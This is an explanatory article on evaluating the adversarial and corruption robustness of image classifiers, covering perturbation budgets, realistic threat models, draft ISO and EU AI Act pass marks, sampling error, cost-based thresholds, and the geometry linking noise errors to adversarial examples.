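Even a correct mathematical proof of robustness doesn't help when the budget is too large, because the proof assumes that the original labels still apply. Another MNIST model was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

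A distance that placed every image nearer to images with the same label than to images with a different one would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because it would let you classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. L2 falls far short of this. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

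The usual budgets for photographs look safer than the one for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In another study, changes of 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. These are only the cases that researchers happened to find, so smaller changes might also alter some labels.

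As with everyday corruptions, people can check whether the attacked images are still recognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) included a human evaluation in its study of how far robustness can rise. A human baseline shows how much of the gap between a model's score and 100% is worth closing. If people can't recognise 5% of the attacked images, a model that scores 95% already matches them. Testers should report how long people had to look at the images, since Carlini and colleagues note that people under time pressure also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

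### Alterations the model was not trained to resist

Training a model against perturbations limited by one distance measure may not protect it against perturbations limited by another. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network under L2, and its accuracy was still quite good at a budget of 4.5. That budget is enough to switch 20 pixels completely from black to white, and Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The L2 accuracy is also only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sharma and Chen had already fooled the network with small changes measured by other distances.

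Gilmer and colleagues then tried attacks with no limit on distance from the original image. They defined the foreground of each image as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and all pixels within two steps of such a pixel. The first attack could change any other pixel. The digit stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It typically needed six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network's parameters or training data.

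Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it can change many pixel values by a large amount, so it can also fall outside the perturbation budget. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) cites a study by Engstrom and colleagues that found that robustness to L∞ perturbations didn't carry over to rotations and shifts.

Gulshad and colleagues compared one gradient-based attack with six other alterations: stretching, waves, a large dot that hides part of the image, noise, blur and faded colours. To make them comparable, they adjusted each one until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points, while keeping the images recognisable. Across five datasets, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on images with the other alterations. Training on stretched, wavy or partly hidden images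 improved accuracy in both cases. The attack had only ten steps, so a stronger attack might reduce that benefit.

Stickers differ in that they change a few pixels by a large amount. Gupta and Passerone list printed patches and stickers among the most widely used physical attacks on vision systems. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but changing those pixels from black to white produces an L2 distance of 8.7, more than 17 times the leaderboard's budget. The leaderboard's two standard tests therefore reveal little about robustness to patches.

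Some newer benchmarks combine several kinds of attack. MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023), as described in Talluri's 2026 preprint *AUTO-ART*, tests 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence that a good score against one attack doesn't extend to all of them, although the worst-case result depends heavily on how severe the strongest settings are. Talluri, an independent researcher, also tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of change.

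### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the usual small budgets don't represent real attackers. They looked for a product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. They classify attackers by what has to survive the alteration:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
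| An appearance identical to the original | None found |
| The content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to avoid detection |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| A message or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes and has no reason to stay within 8/255 if they work better.

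An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, someone submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how to weigh the two kinds of error. He recommends estimating how often an attacker will be present. If errors on clean and attacked images cost the same, the robust model is the better choice once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

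$$p=\frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy lost}+\text{accuracy gained under attack}}$$

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the early PGD-trained network loses 7.6 points of clean accuracy compared with the ordinary model and gains 44 points under attack, so it is worth using only if attacks make up more than 15% of inputs. The current leader loses 1.1 points and gains 73.7, which lowers the threshold to 1.5%. For the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, the average threshold is still about 15%, assuming their ordinary counterparts get nothing right under attack. Robust models now lose much less clean accuracy on small images than they used to, but the calculation counts only attacks within the budget, so it doesn't address the objection that real attackers will ignore the budget.

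Defenders of small budgets accept much of this criticism. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but argue that a model failing against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. This argument holds when the real attacker can make the small changes. Someone who uploads an image file can edit any pixel, so a low score at 8/255 is a serious warning for a content filter, but a weaker one for a camera whose attacker can use only paint and stickers.

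Small budgets also make research easier. An image very close to a labelled one can be given the same label, so a computer can score millions of altered images without anyone labelling them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the original small-change test as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would extend to harder ones. By 2018 the best methods trained models directly for the test and didn't seem to extend to harder problems. Goodfellow still considers the work useful basic research. That is a good reason to publish scores at 8/255, but it doesn't make them good evidence for a buyer that a product is secure.

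### A budget for a road-sign camera

Gilmer and colleagues are sceptical that someone attacking a car's stop-sign classifier would make tiny changes to a sign, because it is much easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it over. The car has to cope with missing signs in any case, so an evaluator can concentrate the classifier test on signs that are still standing and legible but carry dirt, stickers or graffiti.

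The evaluator first chooses a measure of perturbation size that matches what people can do to the sign. Someone at the roadside can add a sticker but can't edit the camera's pixels, and someone with access to the pixels could replace the whole picture. Suppose the sign is 75 centimetres across and appears 60 pixels wide at the distance where the car must recognise it. A sticker 15 centimetres square covers about 5% of the sign and 12 by 12 pixels of the image. An L∞ budget of 8/255, which limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change, would exclude this sticker. It would allow a faint pattern over the entire picture, which would be much harder to produce at the roadside.

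The upper limit should depend on what people can still recognise. The evaluator can show drivers signs with stickers of increasing size, for about as long as they would see them on the road, and find the largest size at which nearly all of them still recognise the sign. If that size is 15 centimetres, the camera should also recognise signs with stickers up to 15 centimetres. Moured and colleagues set the levels of their chart test in a similar way.

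Below that limit, the evaluator can weight each size by how common it is. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose a score that multiplies the accuracy at each size of change by its probability and adds up the results. Any accuracy below a minimum usable level counts as zero. Suppose a survey of real signs and a test with randomly placed stickers give these figures:

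| Sticker width | Share of signs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 5 cm | 6% | 96% |
| 10 cm | 3% | 91% |
| 15 cm | 1% | 70% |

The weighted average is 97.4%. With a minimum usable accuracy of 90%, the largest stickers contribute nothing and the score falls to 96.7%. The minimum can also change which model scores highest. When McCoppin and colleagues set the minimum at 70% on CIFAR-10, a model trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than models trained at larger budgets. Training at larger budgets improved accuracy mainly where it was too low to be useful, and reduced it under small changes.

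Weighting by frequency suits accidental damage, but an attacker chooses the size and design of the sticker. To test for attacks, the evaluator should search for the most harmful pattern and position at the full 15 centimetres, over a range of distances, angles and lighting, and report the accuracy separately. Stating the size limit in centimetres also lets the evaluator reuse it with a new camera, because doubling the resolution would make the same sticker 24 pixels wide, but it would still be the largest that drivers can cope with.

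## What percentage should count as a pass?

No single pass mark suits every AI system, because an error rate that is harmless in one use can be disastrous in another. An international draft standard and the EU's AI Act both require developers to set thresholds in advance, but let them choose the numbers. A developer can justify a number by working out how much harm errors would do. Whether a system passes also depends on which score the pass mark applies to and how the tester accounts for chance.

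### The draft ISO standard

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a general overview from 2021, and Part 2 covers mathematical proof (ISO, 2023). Part 3, on statistical tests, is still a draft and may change before publication. The ISO vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue listed it as under development in June.

Under the December 2025 text of Part 3 (ISO, 2025), the developer first describes the conditions the system should withstand, including their type and intensity, then sets a threshold and justifies it in the documentation. The threshold can apply to the drop in performance under altered conditions or to a failure rate, such as the share of sentences for which a typo changes the model's answer. The system counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop or failure rate is below the threshold. For rare errors,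 the tester can instead estimate the probability of a failure and compare it with a maximum set beforehand.

The draft contains no recommended percentage. The threshold should reflect the task, the use, existing knowledge and good practice. Setting it in advance stops a developer from measuring a drop of 13 points and then declaring 15 acceptable. But a developer who starts without a threshold may choose one during development, after evaluating the model's baseline performance. This is realistic, since perhaps nobody knows at the start what is achievable, but it also lets a developer pick a threshold that the model will easily meet. An outside reviewer should therefore check why the threshold was chosen as well as when.

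Other parts of the procedure are stricter. The tester has to examine each condition separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. Testing combinations is valuable because pairs of alterations did much more damage to Qwen3-8B than single ones. After release, the developer has to collect representative data regularly and apply the same thresholds to it.

The draft's two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and lists FGSM and PGD among the possible methods. It doesn't specify the number of steps or restarts, or require an attack suited to the model. A developer could follow the clause using only one-step FGSM and report a failure rate that is far too low.

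### The EU AI Act

Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 of the AI Act sets a numerical pass mark for high-risk systems. Article 9(8) requires providers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing the system against them. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls such testing a key aspect of Article 9. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle.

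Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 divides the subject differently from most machine-learning research. It treats accidental errors and faults as a matter of robustness (Article 15(4)) and deliberate attempts to alter a system's behaviour as a matter of cybersecurity (Article 15(5)). Accuracy in fog is therefore evidence about robustness in the legal sense, while accuracy under attack is mainly evidence about cybersecurity. A provider should set a separate pass mark for each, because a good average could hide a failure to meet one of the requirements.

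Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers usually test models. A model that misreads blurred scans may be part of a system that detects the blur and sends those scans to a doctor. In that case, the pass mark should apply to the errors that remain after the doctor's check, and the provider also has to test how reliably the system detects blur.

The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

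European standards are meant to turn these general duties into specific requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has accepted and published for this purpose, its system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the areas for which it has requested such standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work.

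CEN-CENELEC has since adopted one standard, in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It had two others out for comment in May: *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity. The robustness standard is much further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows an earlier plan to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. DIN now lists robustness as a separate project.

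| Subject | Document | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | Planned EN 18229-4 | Project started on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | Planned EN 18229-5 | Project started on 4 August 2026 |

The new robustness project began only 16 months before the first group of obligations applies, so providers may have to choose their first pass marks without a European robustness standard. The draft cybersecurity standard has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC cautions in its introduction that the measures can't guarantee protection against every attack.

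### Should a standard set the number?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that vague requirements leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices and could lead to superficial compliance. A provider could choose mild alterations, a metric that makes its model look good and a low pass mark, and in some cases assess its own result. They doubt that Part 3 of the ISO series will solve the problem, because one general document can't cover every context and this one deals only with neural networks.

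Their own examples also show why a universal number would be a mistake. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. Others trained the second to recognise signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the fall in AUROC, a score for how well a system separates patients with a disease from those without it. A five-point limit on that fall would allow very different failures, because the first system's would come from deliberate manipulation and the second's from a change of patients.

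JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way to measure robustness, for every high-risk system. It wants standards to specify how providers should choose suitable metrics and thresholds, and what evidence providers need. Tamponi and colleagues agree that thresholds should depend on context, with less tolerance where errors do more harm. But they disagree with JRC about how much a general standard can achieve, and call for additional standards for each field, along with a shared collection of test methods that experts can update quickly.

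Standards for particular fields seem better where products are similar enough. For example, experts could agree on the scanners, patient groups and image faults that every chest X-ray system should handle, and on a minimum accuracy for each. Developers of more unusual systems would still have to justify their own numbers, but a general standard could at least require them to show how they derived them, so that an outsider could check the reasoning.

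### How the rule changes the verdict

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 71% passes the rule "lose at most 10 points", because it loses nine. It fails the rule "retain at least 90%", because 71 ÷ 80 is 88.75%. The two rules sound equivalent, but the second is stricter for any model that makes errors on clean inputs. If c is clean accuracy, the lowest perturbed accuracies that pass are

$$c-0.10\quad\text{and}\quad 0.90\,c$$

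The second is higher by 0.10 × (1 − c), or a tenth of the clean error rate. The gap is half a percentage point at a clean accuracy of 95% and five points at 50%.

A third option is to set a minimum for perturbed accuracy itself. The table applies all three rules to four models:

| Clean → perturbed accuracy | Lose at most 10 points | Retain at least 90% | Perturbed accuracy at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
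| 95% → 85.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80% → 71% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 70% → 66.5% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 99% → 88% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The bottom model is the most accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs, but it fails both rules that measure a loss. Its developer could make it pass by lowering its clean accuracy to 97%. If perturbed accuracy stayed at 88%, the model would lose only nine points and retain 90.7%. A minimum for perturbed accuracy gives developers no reason to do this, so it should normally be the main rule for a product. A limit on the loss is still useful, because exceeding it warns that the model depends heavily on good conditions.

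The ISO draft allows both performance drops and failure rates, and these can also lead to opposite verdicts. Noise reduces the ten-class classifier's accuracy by 9.5 points, so the classifier passes if the threshold is a 10-point drop. But the noise makes 100 correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, so at least 105 of the 1,000 answers change. If the test requires every answer to stay the same, the failure rate is at least 10.5%, and the classifier fails at a threshold of 10%.

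When a score falls exactly on the threshold, the wording of the rule can determine whether it passes. The classifier retains exactly 90% of its accuracy, so it passes a rule of "at least 90%". The ISO draft requires the loss to be lower than the threshold, so the same classifier fails if the developer expresses the loss as a share of clean accuracy and sets the threshold at 10%.

### Sampling error

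A score from 1,000 images is an estimate of how the model would do on all similar images. Another 1,000 would contain a few more or a few fewer difficult ones, so the retained accuracy would change slightly. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. If testers repeated the test many times with new images, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

For the ten-class classifier, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The calculation starts with what happened to each image:

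| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 850 | 100 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 5 | 45 |

Both accuracies come from the same images, so they tend to rise and fall together. An unusually easy set of images raises both, and much of the effect cancels out when the tester divides one by the other. A paired calculation takes this into account. With B broken answers, G repaired ones, C correct clean answers and P correct perturbed ones, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

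$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{B+G}{C\times P}}=\sqrt{\frac{105}{950\times855}}\approx0.0114$$

The ends of the interval are the retained accuracy multiplied and divided by e raised to 1.96 times this number:

$$0.90\times e^{\pm1.96\times0.0114}\approx0.880\ \text{to}\ 0.920$$

Only the 105 images whose result changed appear in the numerator. Wrongly treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of images would widen the interval to 87.4% to 92.7%. The paired calculation needs the result for each image, so developers should keep these as well as the totals.

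The classifier's result doesn't establish whether its true retained accuracy meets a 90% pass mark. The ISO draft's rule compares the measured figure with the threshold without allowing for sampling error, so a similar model with a true retained accuracy of 89% would pass about one test in six. If its developer tried five separate test sets and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 62%.

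One remedy is to require the lower end of the interval to reach the pass mark. The developer then has to show that the model is good enough, and the model can't pass merely because the test was too small to show otherwise. Proving a small margin takes a large test, however. A model that measured 91% with a similar pattern of errors would need about 3,700 test images for its interval to start at 90%.

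Pass marks for separate classes or conditions need even more data. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 cat images correctly, and adding noise makes it get nine of those wrong without fixing any of its five original errors. It now classifies 86 correctly, so retained accuracy is 90.5%, but the confidence interval is roughly 85% to 97%.

The interval reflects only the random variation from choosing the images. It doesn't account for a camera with a different kind of noise, or for an attack that missed some of the model's errors. A larger test set can make the interval very narrow without solving either problem.

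### Counting only usable accuracy

The score applied to the road signs, which McCoppin and colleagues call expected viable performance, was an average weighted by how common each sticker size was. Their simplest version needs no such weights, but still gives no credit for accuracy below a usable minimum. If a(ε) is accuracy at budget ε, and D is the budget at which accuracy first falls below the minimum, the score is

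$$\text{EVP}=\int_0^D a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This is the area under the accuracy curve up to D. If the test uses only a few sizes of change, a plain average can replace the area.

Suppose two models have these accuracies at five equally likely sizes of change:

| Size of change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 78% | 70% |

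If the minimum is 75%, only the first two results count for model A, and its score is (95 + 90) ÷ 5, or 37. Model B scores 67 because four of its results count. If the minimum rises to 85%, model A still scores 37, but model B falls to 34.8. With the minimum at 90%, model B scores zero.

McCoppin and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared four CIFAR-10 models. The model with ordinary training scored highest when the minimum was above about 95%. A model trained to resist small changes scored highest when it was between 85% and 95%, and models trained on larger changes did best at lower minimums. A buyer therefore has to set the minimum before asking which model is more robust.

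The sharp cut-off also means that a small change in accuracy can change the score a lot. If model A's accuracy at size 2 were 89.9% instead of 90%, its score at a minimum of 90% would fall from 37 to 19. Sampling error alone could easily cause that 0.1-point difference in accuracy. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a gradual cut-off as future work. Until one exists, testers should also publish the full curve.

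McCoppin and colleagues offer default minimums, based on the accuracy of random guessing, for cases where nobody has chosen one. The default is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. A ten-class model with 25% accuracy is wrong three times out of four, so the default may help to compare research models but is far too low for most products. They say the minimum for a real application should depend on its costs and benefits.

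### A pass mark based on the cost of errors

They give the example of a program that reads handwriting for a postal service. If more than 5% of its readings are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the labour the program saves. The same reasoning can produce a pass mark for other systems.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read the amounts on photographed cheques. It saves €0.50 per cheque compared with a clerk, and each misread cheque costs an average of €10 to put right. If clerks make no mistakes, the program breaks even when

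$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{saving per cheque}}{\text{cost per error}}=\frac{0.50}{10}=5\%$$

The program therefore has to read at least 95% of cheques correctly to be worth using.

Now suppose the program reads 98% of sharp photographs correctly, and a fifth of all photographs are blurred. The right pass mark for blurred photographs depends on what the bank can do with them. If the bank can detect the blur and send those cheques to a clerk, it should use the program on blurred photographs only if the program reads at least 95% of them correctly, which is a retained accuracy of 96.9% (95/98).

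If the bank can't separate the blurred photographs, it has to judge the program on all cheques together. Out of 1,000 cheques, the 800 sharp ones save €400 and cause 16 errors, for a net gain of €240. The 200 blurred ones save another €100, so they can cause up to 34 errors before the program loses money. The pass mark for blurred photographs is then an accuracy of 83%, or a retained accuracy of 84.7%.

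This second pass mark depends heavily on how common the blur is. If only 5% of photographs were blurred, it would fall to 38%, because the gain from sharp photographs could offset the losses from many mistakes on the few blurred ones. The bank would still lose money on the average blurred cheque, so detecting the blur and applying the 95% mark is better if detection is cheap.

The test also has to allow for chance. On 1,000 blurred photographs, the program would need to read about 96% correctly for the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to reach 95%.

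### When an attacker chooses the errors

The break-even calculation assumes that errors occur as often in use as in the test and that their average cost is the same. Neither assumption holds when someone causes errors on purpose. A fraudster can look for a cheque that the program misreads, and will choose a profitable mistake, such as reading €100 as €1,000, which costs the bank €900 instead of the assumed €10.

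Suppose the program handles 100,000 cheques a month and reads 98% of the sharp photographs and 95% of the blurred ones correctly. It saves €50,000 and causes €26,000 of accidental losses, so the bank gains €24,000. Twenty-seven successful frauds a month would wipe out that gain but lower the program's overall accuracy only from 97.40% to 97.37%, a change too small for an ordinary accuracy check to detect.

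To deter the fraudster, the bank has to make the attack unprofitable. Suppose each attempt costs the fraudster €30 in effort and risk, and each has the same chance of success. At an attack success rate of 5%, a fraud takes 20 attempts on average. It costs €600 and brings in €900, so it is still worth trying, even though the program withstands 95% of attempts. The attack stops paying when

$$\text{attack success rate}\le\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{gain per success}}=\frac{30}{900}\approx3.3\%$$

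This gives a pass mark of 96.7% for accuracy under attack. If the fraudster can test altered cheques on a copy of the program for one cent each, the same formula gives a pass mark of about 99.999%. No ordinary test could confirm that figure, because even if every attack failed, the tester would need about 270,000 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the success rate was low enough. A better attack could still succeed more often.

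The bank has cheaper options than trying to build such a model. If a clerk checked every large amount, and this limited a fraudster's gain to €100 per cheque, attempts costing €30 each would be profitable only if more than 30% succeeded. The pass mark would then be 70%. If attempts cost one cent each, the pass mark would still be 99.99%, so the bank would also need to keep fraudsters from testing cheques in private.

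## Why does accuracy under noise say little about attacks?

A model can classify 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly and still fail after a change less than a hundredth as large as the noise. Random noise spreads over every direction, and very little of it points towards an error. An attacker finds a direction that leads to an error and moves the image only that way. This is why the digit classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues was more accurate on images with heavy noise than on images with much smaller adversarial changes.

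### Noise near a flat boundary

We can treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that makes up the image. The decision boundary is the surface where the model's answer switches from one label to another. Suppose the boundary is flat near a correctly classified image, and its nearest point is at L2 distance d from the image.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to each of the image's n numbers, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise has a total length of about σ√n, but only the part perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. That part is a weighted sum of the n random values, and because the squares of the weights add up to 1, its standard deviation is σ however large n is. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the label.

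The model fails when the part pointing at the boundary is larger than d. Its error rate under noise, μ, is therefore

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t:

$$\Phi(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{t}e^{-z^2/2}\,dz$$

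The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a value of t. For example, Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to ask whether adversarial examples are closer than a model's errors under noise would suggest. With a σ of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from the clean image. The number of pixels changes the length of the noise but not this distance:

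| Image | Numbers in the image | Length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Noise ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey pixels | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 | 167 |

With three pixels, the typical noise is shorter than the change an attacker needs, but in the large photograph it is 167 times as long as that change. If the attacker's change were spread evenly over the photograph, it would move each number by less than a sixth of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

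An attacker doesn't need to find the best direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an attacker who can only combine m patterns chosen at random. If the image consists of n numbers, this attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest harmful one. When m is 1% of n, the factor is 10. In the large photograph, the attacker would then need a change of length 2.3, which is still only a seventeenth of the length of the noise.

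The rule also holds for boundaries that curve gently. For the attacker with 1% of the patterns, the proof needs a radius of curvature at least 500 times the distance to the boundary, but Fawzi and colleagues report that the rule gave very accurate estimates for several deep networks.

### The isoperimetric bound

A model might seem able to keep its errors farther away if its boundary had a different shape. For noisy images, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. The oldest isoperimetric problem asks how to enclose a given area with the shortest fence, and the answer is a circle. In the version for Gaussian noise, the errors have a fixed probability μ, and the question is how to arrange them so that as few noisy images as possible lie close to one. The answer is to put them all on one side of a flat boundary. For any other arrangement, and any distance r,

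$$P(\text{a noisy image lies within } r \text{ of an error})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

When r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the right-hand side is Φ(0) = 1/2. So if the error rate under noise is at least μ, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For the large photograph, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the model's design. The bound would reach 1.0 only if the error rate fell to Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³. No test set could measure a rate that low, because a tester who ran a billion noisy copies a second would wait about four million years, on average, to see one failure.

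The theorem covers only the noisy copies of an image. The clean image could in principle be far from every error even if its noisy copies, about 39 away from it, are close to one. The bound also applies to one image at a time. An error rate of 1% over a test set might come from a few images that always fail, in which case we could infer nothing from it about the others. But when Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 model on noise with a σ of 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.31 of an error.

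Random testing can miss nearby errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network classified 20 million random points correctly. They then searched for errors without leaving the sphere, so the correct label couldn't change. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

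Another network in that study, designed to suit the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but its parameters implied that it would still misclassify some others. A perfect score on random points therefore couldn't distinguish a flawless model from a vulnerable one.

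For some tasks, no model can be perfectly accurate under attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on accuracy under attack that apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary inputs. These limits matter only when the attacker's budget is large enough to turn images from different classes into the same picture, as with the uniform grey image.

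### Predicted and observed distances

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image, up to a distance of 1. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so some true distances may be shorter.

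They also plotted individual images in detail, including these two:

| Image | σ | Noisy copies given one wrong label | Length of the noise | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 0.04 | 0.21% ("frog") | 2.2 | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda | 0.08 | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") | 31.4 | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The CIFAR-10 row seems to contain a mistake, because the formula gives 0.115 for an error rate of 0.21% and 0.081 for 2.1%. With either rate, the formula is accurate to within a factor of two, even though the noise is 14 times as long as the harmful change for one image and 166 times as long for the other.

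The panda also shows how a tester could misuse the formula. The search in the table looked only for the label "miniature poodle". When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an error at a distance of 0.024, where the model called the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat, the model would make this error about 38% of the time under the same noise. A tester who counted only "miniature poodle" errors would overestimate the distance to the nearest error tenfold.

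Ford and colleagues checked the isoperimetric bound by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running a 200-step PGD attack from each copy. For all five models, the median distance from a noisy image to an error was already close to the theoretical maximum. Rearranging the same number of errors could hardly have increased that distance, so increasing it would require fewer errors under noise, which is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 model trained on noise with a σ of 0.15 got 99.9% of its noisy training images right but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

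### Do the two kinds of robustness improve together?

Ford and colleagues conclude that they do, at least for noise: adversarial training raised accuracy under noise, and training on noise moderately improved resistance to small attacks. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two are independent. Yet their results for adversarial training look much alike. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on PGD attacks:

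| Alteration | Ford and colleagues: accuracy | Laugros and colleagues: retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5% → 77.8% | 81% → 95% |
| Blur | 74.6% → 81.8% | 78% → 94% |
| Brightness | 94.0% → 87.1% | 94% → 87% |
| Contrast | 92.2% → 77.0% | 87% → 75% |
| Average of all alterations | 76.3% → 80.9% | 85% → 85% |

In both studies, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under changes in brightness and contrast. The studies' averages differ largely because they used different mixes of corruptions. Noise and blur make up eight of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 average, but only two of the ten used by Laugros and colleagues, who deliberately removed overlapping corruptions and added others, such as rotation. Calling their result "independent" is therefore misleading, because the average stayed the same only because large gains and losses canceled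 out.

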